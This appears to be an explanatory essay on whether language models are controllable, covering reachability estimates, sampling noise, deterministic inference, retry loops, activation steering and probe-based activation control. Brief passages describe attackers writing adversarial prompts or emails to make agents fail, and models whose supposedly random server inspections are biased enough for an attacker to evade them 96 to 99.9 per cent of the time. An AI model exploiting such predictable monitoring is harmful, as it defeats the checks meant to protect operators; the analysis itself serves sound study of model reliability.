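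The number of starting texts comes from a similar argument. Suppose a bin is reachable from fewer than 1 − α of all starting texts. The probability that it is nevertheless reachable from all k texts in a random sample is less than (1 − α)ᵏ. Cheng and colleagues combine this with Markov's inequality, a standard bound on how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, and obtain

k ≥ log(ε·δ_C) / log(1 − α).

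Here ε is the amount of wrongly included outcomes the tester will tolerate, and δ_C is the accepted probability of exceeding that amount. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, the result is log(0.0025)/log(0.9) = 56.9, so the tester needs 57 starting texts.

Running 104 conversations for each of these 57 texts does not give 95 per cent confidence in the overall result, because each text has its own 5 per cent chance of an incomplete estimate. The probability that all 57 estimates are complete could be as low as 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5 per cent. The overall confidence in the theorem is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ, where δ_R is the error allowed for each of the k starting texts. If δ_C is 0.05, an overall confidence of 95 per cent would require δ_R to be zero.

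Cheng and colleagues used a program to find the division of the error that needs the fewest conversations. In the formality experiment, the result was 61 starting texts with 204 conversations each, 12,444 in total. That corresponds to a δ_C of about 0.032 and a δ_R of about 0.0003. The error allowed per starting text, δ_R, is therefore less than a hundredth of 5 per cent, but this takes only about twice as many conversations as 5 per cent would, because the required sample grows with the logarithm of 1/δ_R.

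### Two weak points in the estimate

The theorems are slightly stronger than the procedure supports. GenCtrl keeps a bin only if it is reached from every sampled starting text, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the result always contains the true α-controllable set. Their own example contradicts this, because each sentence length in it is reachable from three openings out of four. If the remaining opening never produces that length, GenCtrl drops the length once that opening is sampled. In a run with 61 starting texts, a bin that 95 per cent of texts can reach and the others never produce would be kept only about 4 per cent of the time. A bin that GenCtrl labels "not controllable" may therefore be reachable from the great majority of starting texts.

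The procedure can also include bins that it shouldn't. Suppose a bin receives 6 per cent of conversations from most starting texts but only 4 per cent from a fifth of them. With p = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the bin doesn't belong to the α-controllable set. But even at 4 per cent, at least one of 204 conversations will almost certainly end in the bin, so the estimate will nearly always include it. The proof doesn't account for such cases, so the stated 95 per cent isn't strictly guaranteed.

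Despite both problems, the measurements provide useful information about a model, though not quite the guarantee in the theorem. Any bin that GenCtrl includes turned up from every starting text in the sample, and any bin that it excludes failed to turn up from at least one.

### Formality, word length and object counts

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues prompted three small open models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, to write stories of a given formality. A separate neural network scored each story's formality from 0 to 1. If the score missed the requested one, the next message included both scores and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Each conversation had up to five turns. In the zero-shot version the model received only the request, while in the five-shot version it first received five sample sentences with formality levels from 0 to 100 per cent.

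Without examples, none of the three models covered the whole range within five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, report that Gemma3-4B covered barely half the range. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached full coverage by the fifth turn and SmolLM3-3B reached 57 per cent. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered more of the range with five examples and one turn than with five turns of feedback and no examples, while SmolLM3-3B covered less.

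Full coverage is a fairly loose standard here because GenCtrl counts every value within 0.1 of an observed score as reached. From any one starting text, five stories scoring 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would therefore cover the entire range.

The conversations often overshot the target, even though the feedback included exact numbers. One published dialogue with Qwen3-4B went well. Asked for 25.65 per cent formality, the model scored 12.27 on its first attempt and 25.24 on its second. Another dialogue asked for 96.31 per cent, and the first reply scored 99.72. After being told that this was too formal, the model produced near-identical sentences that scored between 99.6 and 99.7. On its fifth turn it repeated its second answer word for word. These misses fall within the tolerance of 0.1, so they count as successes in the coverage figure, but the feedback wasn't correcting the error.

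Feedback works well on a linear plant partly because the controller has a rough estimate of how much a given input will change the output. There is no such estimate for the message "too formal", which may change one word or the whole style. The template that Cheng and colleagues used did not estimate the size of this change. A controller that adjusted its wording based on how the model had responded to earlier messages might have done better, but they left controller design to later work.

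Larger models were easier to control. Across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage of the formality range rose with size. Accuracy improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then levelled off. Even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Cheng and colleagues point out that random scores would miss by a third, but a model that ignored the request and always wrote text with a score of 0.5 would also miss by only 0.25 on average.

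Success on one task didn't predict success on another. With five examples, Gemma3-4B could produce 80 per cent of the string lengths from 1 to 10 characters. When asked for sentences with a given average word length, it covered 61 per cent of the range. Qwen3-4B, which had done best on formality, covered 7 per cent of the word-length range. It tended to fall back on stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat".

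When the task was to write an odd or an even number, Qwen3-4B made no errors. SmolLM3-3B was right most of the time but failed the controllability test. A model can have high average accuracy even if there are a few starting texts from which it never produces one of the two answers.

Image generators had trouble with counting. Cheng and colleagues requested images of 0 to 20 objects on a white background, for 80 kinds of object, and counted the results with an automatic detector. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects. Its counts rose with the number requested, with a correlation above 0.9, but results varied widely between kinds of object. Some of the error may come from the detector.

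### Hitting a target without knowing how

Coverage shows only that some of the chosen inputs produce a target, and these may not be the inputs that ask for it. The clearest example comes from Cheng and colleagues, who asked image generators for specific colour saturations. FLUX-s and SDXL covered the whole range, but the correlation between requested and obtained saturation was below 0.1. An operator who asked for 30 per cent would get an almost arbitrary value. To hit a target, the operator would have to search earlier results for an input that produced it, and that input might not work from the current starting point.

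For this reason, Cheng and colleagues report calibration separately from coverage. In the formality test with five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B both had full coverage, but Qwen3-4B followed the requests more closely, with a median error of 0.09. Calibration matters more than coverage to a buyer who wants to adjust a model's tone by degrees.

The results also depend on the inputs that the tester chose. Cheng and colleagues call their theorems "distribution-free" because they apply to any distribution of inputs, but list as a limitation that findings from one distribution don't carry over to another. Amo Alonso and Pavone go further and write that a certificate of this kind "holds independent of any particular prompt distribution". That can't be right for the formality results, where adding five examples to the request raised the coverage of two models to 100 per cent. The claim also contradicts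 the limitations section of GenCtrl, which Amo Alonso co-authored.

Amo Alonso and Pavone also describe the uncovered part of Gemma3-4B's range as provably unreachable by any permitted series of interventions. The data support the weaker claim that this template of requests and feedback did not reach those values from every sampled starting text. Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that some input reaches the formality levels they requested, including the extremes. A search like the one in 2023 would probably find many more such inputs.

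The choice of inputs matters even more in a safety test. If a tester samples polite requests and never sees a dangerous output, the theorem limits how often polite requests produce one. This limit does not apply to an attacker who looks for unusual prompts, because those come from a different distribution. A bin that receives one conversation in a thousand is far below p = 0.05, but in a service with a million conversations a day, that is a thousand conversations daily.

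Lowering p or testing several attributes at once requires a larger sample. Two attributes with ten bins each give 100 combinations. A model that produced all of them equally often would put only 1 per cent of conversations in each, so p can be at most 0.01 and the sample for each starting text rises to 757. With three attributes, it rises to 9,899. Attributes that vary together fill fewer combinations, so the sample can be somewhat smaller. The same limit on p applied to the word-length task, which had about 80 bins. No model can land in every bin at least 5 per cent of the time, so even one that followed every instruction perfectly would have failed the formal definition.

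### Larger models

The largest language model in the GenCtrl experiments had 14 billion parameters, and in November 2026 Amo Alonso and Pavone still used the Gemma3-4B result as their example. No comparable estimate of reachable sets seems to exist for the strongest current models. Other studies have measured whether larger models follow requests about style, but this is more relevant to calibration than to reachability.

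*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested models that included GPT-4.1 and Llama3.3-70B on requests to change properties of a text, such as its reading difficulty and formality. Newer or larger models within a family sometimes came closer to the target, but all the models had severe side effects, changing properties the user hadn't asked them to change. More detailed instructions, a numerical scale and warnings about what to avoid helped only slightly. GenCtrl's main tests would not detect these side effects because they measure one attribute at a time. For example, a model could cover the whole formality range while making every formal text harder to read.

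*The First Few Tokens Matter* (October 2026) gives more recent figures on how often models follow instructions about the form of their written reasoning, the text they produce before answering. The table gives the average rate at which three open models complied.

| Instruction about the reasoning text | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the first person | 6% | 2% | 81% |
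| Number the sentences | 0% | 7% | 77% |
| Add a prefix to sentences | 2% | 5% | 74% |
| Leave out a given word | 23% | 18% | 57% |
| Write in Spanish | 2% | 10% | 47% |
| Replace letters with digits and symbols | 2% | 15% | 28% |
| Add an ending to sentences | 5% | 13% | 25% |
| Write in capitals | 3% | 15% | 23% |

Model size explains little of the difference. GPT-OSS-120B has nearly four times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, yet both failed to follow most of the instructions. GLM-5.2 did much better, but still wrote in capitals less than a quarter of the time when told to. Reasoning text may be especially hard to control, so the rates for ordinary answers could be much higher.

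These rates measure how well a plain instruction works. Qwen3-32B scored zero for numbered sentences, but numbered reasoning may still be in its reachable set, because a different prompt might produce it.

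## Why sampled outputs break the classical definition of controllability

With greedy decoding, an operator can expect a prompt that worked once to work again. Deployed systems usually sample, so a prompt only changes the probability of the desired output. Kalman's definition requires an input that is certain to take the system to the target. By that standard, neither a sampled language model nor an aeroplane in gusty air is controllable, yet engineers control aeroplanes well. This leaves open whether a language model is uncontrollable in some way that an aeroplane is not.

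### The argument in four premises

The case against controllability has four premises:

1. In use, the operator acts on the model only through its context.
2. The context fixes a probability distribution, and the output is a draw from it.
3. Training produced the map from contexts to distributions. Nobody knows this map in a form that allows them to calculate the right context for a desired output.
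4. Other people and programs write into the same context.

The conclusion is that no input guarantees the operator a chosen trajectory, meaning a particular sequence of outputs from start to finish.

Amo Alonso and Pavone describe much the same situation in equations. The model produces an action from the context, and the next context depends on the old one, the action and whatever the operator adds. The outside world also affects the next context through a rule that nobody has modelled, so the operator can't predict how an addition will change it. The operator also sees only a measured feature of each action.

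Random sampling is enough to break the classical definition of controllability, which requires an input that is certain to bring the system to the chosen state. If every token has a nonzero probability, so does every wrong output, whatever the prompt. No prompt can then guarantee the chosen output, even if the operator knows exactly how prompts determine output probabilities and nobody else adds text to the context.

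Kalman's definition only requires that a suitable input exists, so a system can meet it even if the map is unknown. The unknown map still matters to an operator who has to find that input and judge how reliable it is.

Text from outsiders is a different problem because it may not be random. A 99 per cent success rate on ordinary emails is little help in predicting how the agent will handle an email that somebody wrote to make it fail.

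### Long runs and small error rates

Suppose an agent has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, provided that all its earlier steps were right. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, it would need a chance of about 99.99 per cent at each step.

The scores determine how close to certain the intended token can be at each step. If its score is 20 higher than an alternative's, the alternative has a probability of about e⁻²⁰, or 2 in a billion, at temperature 1. With 100,000 such alternatives, the chance of sampling any of them is about 0.02 per cent, so a reply of 1,000 tokens would match the intended text exactly only 81 per cent of the time. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap to 40, which reduces the chance of any deviation in the whole reply to less than one in a billion,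 but not to zero.

The 37 per cent applies when every step has to be right. In many tasks, an agent can recover from a mistake. If it mistypes a command, for example, it can read the error message and try again. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 50 per cent chance of getting back at each step. After 100 steps it has a 98 per cent chance of being on track, although the chance of a run without mistakes is still 37 per cent. An operator is therefore much more likely to get the intended result than the exact intended trajectory.

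A model generating text token by token can't delete a token, but it can write a correction, so Amo Alonso and Pavone's statement that "early errors compound irreversibly" is too strong as a general claim. Recovery may still be poor, as they point out, because in the early stages of training the model always continues from correct text and gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Later training by reinforcement learning does use the model's own outputs.

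### When truncation makes a step certain

Many systems set the probability of some tokens to zero. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) ran the Qwen3 models at the recommended settings, a temperature of 0.6 with top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20, which let the sampling program choose from at most 20 tokens at each step.

Top-p sampling can remove the randomness from a step. When p is 0.95 and one token has a probability of at least 0.95, the program discards all the others. An agent that gave the intended token a probability of 99 per cent at each of 100 steps would then succeed every time, instead of 37 per cent of the time without truncation. With truncation, a prompt can therefore guarantee a trajectory.

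Truncation weakens the argument, but it doesn't make the model controllable in Kalman's sense. It makes some outputs certain by making others impossible, and it chooses between them by probability alone, so it can discard the token an operator wants and keep a harmful one. Banning particular tokens requires software outside the model.

### Repeatability at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should remove the random draw. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

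Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding loses the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many requests in one batch, and its software adds numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. The reply to one customer therefore depends on how many others are using the service at that moment, which makes their traffic a disturbance in the control-theory sense.

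Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that the order no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for a later version.

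Greedy decoding doesn't make replies the same on every machine. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors can change greedy outputs considerably. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning.

Rounding can only change a greedy choice when the two highest scores are almost equal, so it doesn't affect a prompt for which the target's next token scores highest by a clear margin at every step. In practice, an operator who accepts the drawbacks of greedy decoding and keeps the hardware fixed can use it to remove the random draw. The operator still doesn't know which prompt to use, and outsiders can still write into the context.

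Sampling can be repeatable too. The LMSYS software lets users set a seed, the number that starts the random number generator, for each request. An operator could try seeds until one gives a good reply, then save that seed. The operator then chooses the draw, so it is no longer a disturbance. But a saved seed guarantees the same reply only for exactly the same context, so it is little help for an agent that reads new emails every day.

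### The objection from noisy plants

Randomness alone doesn't stop engineers from controlling a plant. Take the system

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where w is random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. An operator who wants x to be 5 can measure x at each step and set u = 5 − 1.2x. The next state is then 5 + w. If the noise has the usual bell-shaped distribution, x is exactly 5 with probability zero but within 0.2 of it about 95 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the noise would build up, and after ten steps the standard deviation would be 0.92.

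*Partial controllability of stochastic linear systems* proves that linear systems with several common types of noise are never exactly controllable, so they fail the strict definition too. Control theorists responded by relaxing the definition. In *On concepts of controllability for deterministic and stochastic systems*, the operator must be able to bring the state as close as desired to any target, with probability as close to 1 as desired. A linear system with additive Gaussian noise meets this definition at every time horizon exactly when the same system without the noise is approximately controllable. An engineer can therefore check the relaxed definition by removing the noise and applying Kalman's rank test.

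That theorem is about continuous time, where the operator can keep correcting until the last instant. In discrete time, the operator can't correct the noise in the last step, so the standard deviation in the example can't go below 0.1. Similarly, the operator can't correct the randomness in sampling a language model's last token.

The relaxed definition works because the plant splits into a known part that the input controls and a noise term that the input doesn't affect. Soatto and colleagues write a language model in a similar form:

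x(t+1) = f(x(1), …, x(t)) + n(t),

where f is the trained map and n is the noise from sampling. Any random output can be written as an average plus a remainder, so the form by itself proves little. What matters is whether the noise is independent of the input.

In a language model, the sampling noise depends on the prompt, so the operator can't change the average output without also changing the noise. Suppose the model has to answer yes or no, and we count yes as 1 and no as 0. A prompt that makes yes 90 per cent likely gives an average of 0.9 and a variance of 0.09. A prompt that makes it 99 per cent likely gives an average of 0.99 and a variance of about 0.01. Each answer is also either yes or no, so an unlucky draw gives the operator the wrong answer, whereas noise in a plant steered to a value of 5 still leaves it near 5.

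The dependence also has an advantage, because a clear prompt can bring the variance of the answer close to zero, while the plant's operator cannot reduce the standard deviation of 0.1.

Control theory does cover some systems in which the input affects the noise. Lü and Wang (2026), in *A Unified Kalman-Type Classification of Controllability for Linear Stochastic Systems*, study

dy = (Ay + Bu)dt + Σⱼ(Cⱼy + Dⱼu)dWⱼ.

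The first bracket is the drift, the steady part of the motion. Each dWⱼ is a source of random noise, and its strength depends on the state y and the input u. They compare four goals, each with a set deadline:

- reaching zero exactly
- coming as close as desired to zero
- coming as close as desired to any target
- reaching any target exactly, even one that itself depends on the noise

These are all equivalent in a deterministic linear system with fixed targets. Here the first three are still equivalent, but the last is harder and needs more inputs than the number of noise sources times the number of state variables.

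All four goals also require some combination of inputs that changes the drift without adding noise. The system dy = u dt + u dW has no such combination, because its only input adds noise whenever the operator uses it. Even an operator who knows the equation can cut the average squared distance from zero by at most 63 per cent per unit of time. The operator can bring the state close to zero given enough time, but not arbitrarily close by a set deadline.

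The need for a noise-free input is the closest thing in that theory to a description of what kind of split a random system needs. Nobody has shown that prompts for a language model contain anything like a noise-free direction, and the theorem doesn't apply directly because it assumes a linear system with known matrices. The theory is also young. In 2016, Lü and Zhang's *A Mini-Course on Stochastic Control* described controllability theory for stochastic systems as not well developed, even when the state is a finite list of numbers.

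The noisy-plant objection therefore refutes the claim that a random draw makes control impossible. It doesn't show that a language model is controllable in the way a noisy plant is, because engineers establish a plant's controllability from its equations.

### Reaching a target with probability near 1

Soatto and colleagues relax the definition for language models. In their Definition 4, a model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text leads the model to it within a limited number of steps with probability close to 1. A sentence is meaningful if it can be made by combining, completing or cutting up passages found on the internet. This excludes random strings of tokens but allows falsehoods and nonsense that a person might have posted.

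From any one starting text, at most one complete sentence can have a probability above one half. An operator therefore needs at least as many starting texts as there are target sentences. In Definition 4 the starting text is a single token, which allows only tens of thousands of starting texts. That is fewer than the number of target sentences, so no model could meet the definition as written. Soatto and colleagues later let the user write part of a sentence and then take turns with the bot, which allows many more inputs. They also replace sentences with meanings, which leaves fewer targets.

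Soatto and colleagues' positive result depends on two assumptions about the model. The first is that it is "well-trained", which formally means that every sentence it produces with more than some minimum probability is meaningful. This limits how often the model writes gibberish, but doesn't imply that a user can get it to express every meaning. That follows from the second assumption, a postulate that the map between meanings is effectively invertible. They call this postulate "the most fragile element" of their analysis and say that testing it would take experiments that weren't feasible at the time.

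They also prove two theorems, but the equations behind them leave out the sampling noise, so the theorems concern a user who takes turns with a deterministic bot. One shows that the last few tokens are controllable if, with the rest of the text held fixed, changing one particular token can produce every possible next token, and each choice produces a different one.

Real models don't meet this condition at the level of tokens. If a text ends with "two plus two equals", many different changes to one earlier word will leave "four" as the next token. Soatto and colleagues accept that the map between sentences isn't one-to-one and assume a one-to-one map only for meanings. So the claim about probability near 1 depends on the postulate, which already includes the words "with high probability".

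Bhargava and colleagues object that a theory restricted to meaningful sentences is hard to use in practice because it excludes unusual inputs and outputs. This matters most for security, since an attacker can type gibberish.

The definition is still useful without the general theorem. An engineer can choose a list of targets, a deadline and a required probability, such as 99 per cent, and test whether particular prompts reach the targets by the deadline with at least that probability. Sampling makes this test harder to pass. When Cheng and colleagues turned sampling on, the models' outputs varied more, especially when the task was to write an odd or an even number, and followed the requests less closely.

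### Steering the average and the spread

An operator of a noisy plant can also aim for a distribution of outcomes. In the example above, setting u = 5 − 1.2x gives an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the operator could add random variation to the input to widen the spread. *Optimal Covariance Steering for Discrete-Time Linear Stochastic Systems* (2022) shows more generally that if the system is controllable and meets one further technical condition, the operator can reach any final spread greater than the noise of the last step. This result again assumes that the noise is independent of the state and the input.

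For a language model, an average makes sense only for something measurable, such as a reply's length, or for a choice among listed options. A prompt can state the desired probabilities for such a choice, but the model may not follow them. Gu and colleagues gave models requests such as picking a number from 0 to 9 with equal probability or drawing from a bell curve, and repeated each request many times in separate calls. Statistical tests rejected the requested distribution for all four models in their main comparison, including Gemini-3.0-Pro. Changing the temperature, top-p or top-k didn't fix the problem.

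Such failures could matter in practice. In one test, a model had to choose which of four servers to inspect and was told to give each an equal chance, so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. With equal chances, an attacker who hits one server succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini-3 Flash inspected one server so rarely that an attacker who knew the pattern would succeed 96.6 per cent of the time. For Gemini-3.1 Pro and Gemini-3.5 Flash, the figure was 99.9 per cent.

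Part of the bias seems to come from the later stages of training. Gu and colleagues also directly examined the probabilities that models assigned to the digits 0 to 9 when asked to choose one at random. The reasoning version of OLMo3-7B assigned a probability of 69 per cent to the digit 3. The base version, which had not had this later training, assigned each digit between 6 and 14 per cent.

Feedback helped in one case. When Gemini-2.5-Pro could see all the numbers it had drawn so far, its draws from 0 to 9 were reasonably even, although it tended to avoid numbers close to the last one. When it could see only the last number, its draws were still strongly biased. Models could also convert random numbers supplied from outside into a simple target distribution. A harness can therefore supply the randomness itself, or pick the server without using the model.

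These experiments show that an operator can't set the probabilities of a model's actions simply by stating them. They tested only plain requests, so some other prompt might produce the right distribution.

### Trying again until it works

A Markov decision process is a standard model of control under randomness. At each step the operator chooses an action, which along with the current state determines the probability of each possible next state. A language model fits this description, with the text as the state and the operator's additions as actions. A target is almost surely reachable if following some rule for choosing actions leads to it with probability 1, given unlimited time.

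Retrying is the simplest such rule. If each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success and a failure does no damage, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 99.99 per cent. No fixed number of attempts guarantees success, but with unlimited retries the probability of never succeeding is zero.

*Managing the Stochastic* (2025) applies this idea to software engineering. It pairs each piece of generated work with a deterministic check, such as a test the code must pass, and the system tries again after a failure. If repeated attempts don't help, the system changes the context, then goes back to an earlier step, and finally asks a person. In experiments with 13 models, this raised success rates by up to 66 percentage points. It couldn't make up for a bad plan, because if a plan can't work, every attempt to carry it out has zero probability of success.

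The method also needs failures to be reversible. Suppose that 60 per cent of attempts succeed, 39 per cent fail harmlessly and 1 per cent send a confidential file to the wrong person. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of succeeding before such an accident is 0.60/0.61, or 98.4 per cent. When the number of states and actions is finite, almost-sure reachability depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Making the accident a thousand times rarer would help, but the probability of success would stay below 1 unless the accident were impossible.

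The definition is also too easy to satisfy when time is unlimited. Soatto and colleagues point out that a model which can draw any token behaves like a random walk that eventually reaches every state. If it never stopped writing, it would produce any given text with probability 1, even without an operator. They suggest setting a time limit for reaching the state, such as a prompt engineer's working day. Rare errors also become likely over many steps. An error with a one-in-a-million chance at each step has a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once in a million steps.

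### What remains of "not controllable"

When every token has a nonzero probability, no prompt can guarantee an output that the model has to generate itself. Every plant with additive noise has the same limitation. However, a prompt can guarantee some outputs if the operator uses greedy decoding, truncation or a fixed seed.

A more important difference from the noisy plant is that nobody can work out in advance how reliable a prompt will be. The plant's 95 per cent follows from the equation and the size of the noise. For a language model, anyone who can see the token probabilities can multiply them to get the exact probability of one reply to one context. But operators usually want the probability of a large set of replies, such as all those that reveal a password, and there are too many to add up. Future contexts will also include emails and web pages that don't exist yet.

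Testers can estimate an agent's reliability by running repeated trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent is right at least 99.99 per cent of the time, they need about 30,000 independent trials with no failures. As with GenCtrl's estimates, the result applies only to contexts like those tested.

High probability is often enough, especially when mistakes do little harm. A program that drafts emails for a person to check can be useful even if one draft in twenty is bad. It is also possible to guarantee how a plant behaves when the model that helps run it has no guarantees. In Du and Chan's stability argument, a bound on the model's errors is enough to keep the plant within some distance of its target if the conventional control loop tolerates small disturbances. That distance grows with the error bound and with the time between calls to the model. In the thermostat example,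 software could enforce such a bound by rejecting any temperature outside a permitted range, even if nobody knew how the model chose it.

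## Acting on activations or weights instead of prompts

The case against controllability assumes that the operator acts on the model only through its context. That is true of a customer typing into a chat window, but a developer who has the weights can also change them, or change the activations while the model runs. This is the strongest reply to that case, because adding inputs can make an uncontrollable system controllable.

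It addresses only that premise, though. The sampling program still draws tokens at random after the developer has changed the activations, and outsiders can still write into the context. The developer also has to know which change will produce the desired text.

### How activation steering works

Each layer adds its own result to the activation vectors it receives, one for every token position, so a change in one layer carries through to the later ones. Many features of a text, such as its language, seem to correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors. Activation steering estimates such a direction and pushes the activations along it, usually as follows:

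1. The developer collects two sets of texts that differ in one feature, such as German and English versions of the same questions and answers.
2. The model processes each text, and the developer records the activation vector at a chosen layer and position, often the last token.
3. Subtracting the English average from the German average gives the steering vector v, known as a difference of means.
4. While the model generates text, the software adds λv to the activations at that layer, often at every token position. The number λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes away from the feature.

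Suppose activations had only two entries. If the German texts gave (4, 1) and (6, 3) and the English ones (1, 2) and (3, 4), the averages would be (5, 2) and (2, 3), and v would be (3, −1). With λ = 0.5, steering would turn an activation of (2, 2) into (3.5, 1.5).

A steering vector's effect can vary greatly between inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports this for all seven kinds of prompt used to compute the vectors. Vectors for the same behaviour had similar average effects but pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 (1 means the same direction).

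Activations would be trivially controllable if developers could add any vector to them, because they could add the difference between the target activations and those the layer computed. At the last layer, this would let them choose almost any next token, which is no more informative than typing the token into the text. Steering is more interesting when a single fixed vector changes a general feature and the model still generates the specific content.

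### Activations that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. An unsteered model turns each prompt into one activation vector at a given layer and position. All possible prompts can be listed one after another, so these vectors form a countable set, which leaves out almost all of the continuous activation space.

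Three theorems concern where steering lands:

- If the weights and the steering vector are random draws from a continuous distribution, the probability that a steered activation equals an unsteered activation from any prompt is zero.
- The same holds for a difference-of-means vector, even though it comes from the model's own activations. This requires mild conditions on the example texts, for instance that they don't all have the same length.
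- If someone picks a vector that forces a match at one token position, the activations at the next position almost surely differ.

The proofs treat the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from a candidate prompt as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. For example, x² − 2 is zero at only two points on the number line. Mishra and colleagues therefore need only one setting of the weights at which the distance isn't zero, and they construct such settings. In the simplest, almost all weights are zero and the activation depends only on the token's position. There are countably many pairs of texts to compare, so the exceptions together still have probability zero. To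 extend this to trained models, they use an earlier result that different prompts almost surely keep different activations after a finite amount of training from a random start.

They also tested three open models with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using two steering vectors and ten prompts for each. A program tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the one whose activation matched, and moved to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. The nearest tokens mostly reproduced the original prompt, which produces unsteered behaviour.

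That search considered only prompts of the same length as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the prompt. With many examples, a Llama model behaved more like the steered model, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

### The same text from different activations

Mishra and colleagues' theorems don't support their conclusion that no real prompt makes a model show its steered behaviour. The theorems also apply to a steering vector scaled down until it changes no tokens. With greedy decoding, the steered and unsteered models then produce the same text, so the original prompt reproduces the steered text even though its activations differ from the steered ones.

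The theorems also don't establish how close a prompt can get to the steered activations. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to later work. In one of their experiments, a model told to copy a steered text included in the prompt did so word for word while its activations still differed from the steered ones, which shows that producing the same text doesn't require an exact match.

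*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, shows that adding text to a prompt can sometimes reproduce the effect of a steering vector. Akar computed a vector that made small models answer in German. A program then searched for a string of tokens that, when appended to the prompt, would affect the activations as similarly as possible to the vector. The string reproduced the vector's behaviour almost perfectly, and it also worked well with other prompts and other models. The method's success depends on the behaviour, so the German result may not hold for other steering vectors.

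Work in the other direction also suggests that different internal changes can produce similar results. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained steering vectors to imitate the effect of prompts and found that quite different sets of vectors could bring the activations close to the prompted ones. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) derives the condition for a stricter, exact match, in which a prompt and an added vector change an activation by the same amount. The condition depends on the current activation, so a vector that meets it at one token may not meet it at the next.

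Even the claim about exact activations holds only for idealised models that calculate with real numbers. A model whose activation vectors have 2,048 entries of 16 bits each can represent about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ different vectors at one position. If its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰²¹⁴ prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some prompts must share a vector. This doesn't mean any prompt produces a given steered activation. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't cover such rounding, although a model with 4-bit weights gave similar results in their tests.

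Steering therefore lets a developer reach internal states that prompts can't, but nobody has shown that it can produce texts that prompts can't. Its practical advantage over a prompt is that it doesn't share a channel with outside text. Someone whose email enters the context can influence the activations, but can't remove or rewrite the vector that the developer's software adds.

### Keeping a reading within bounds

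A fixed vector pushes the activations by the same amount whether or not they need it. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, distinguish this kind of steering from control, which guarantees that the activations end up in a specified region. They train a linear probe for each layer, a simple classifier that estimates a property of the text, such as toxicity, from the activation vector x. The probe computes a weighted sum w·x and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above the permitted maximum, the software adds

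θ = (c − w·x) w / ‖w‖²,

where c is the weighted sum that corresponds to the maximum score. This is the smallest change that brings the score down to the limit. If the score is already within bounds, the software adds nothing.

For example, let w = (3, 4) and x = (1, 0.5). The weighted sum is 5, which the logistic function converts to a score of 0.993. If the maximum allowed score is 0.5, c is 0 and θ is −5/25 times (3, 4), or (−0.6, −0.8). The new activation is (0.4, −0.3), with a weighted sum of 0 and a score of 0.5.

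The guarantee holds by construction, but it covers only the probe's reading. In the tests, every reading ended up in the permitted range. Lower limits gave fewer toxic or negative texts, but even the most extreme settings didn't eliminate them. A guarantee about the text itself would require a probe that is right about every activation the model can reach, and Cheng and Amo Alonso say that such assumptions rarely hold in practice. Their probes were correct about 90 per cent of the time for toxicity and 80 per cent for sentiment.

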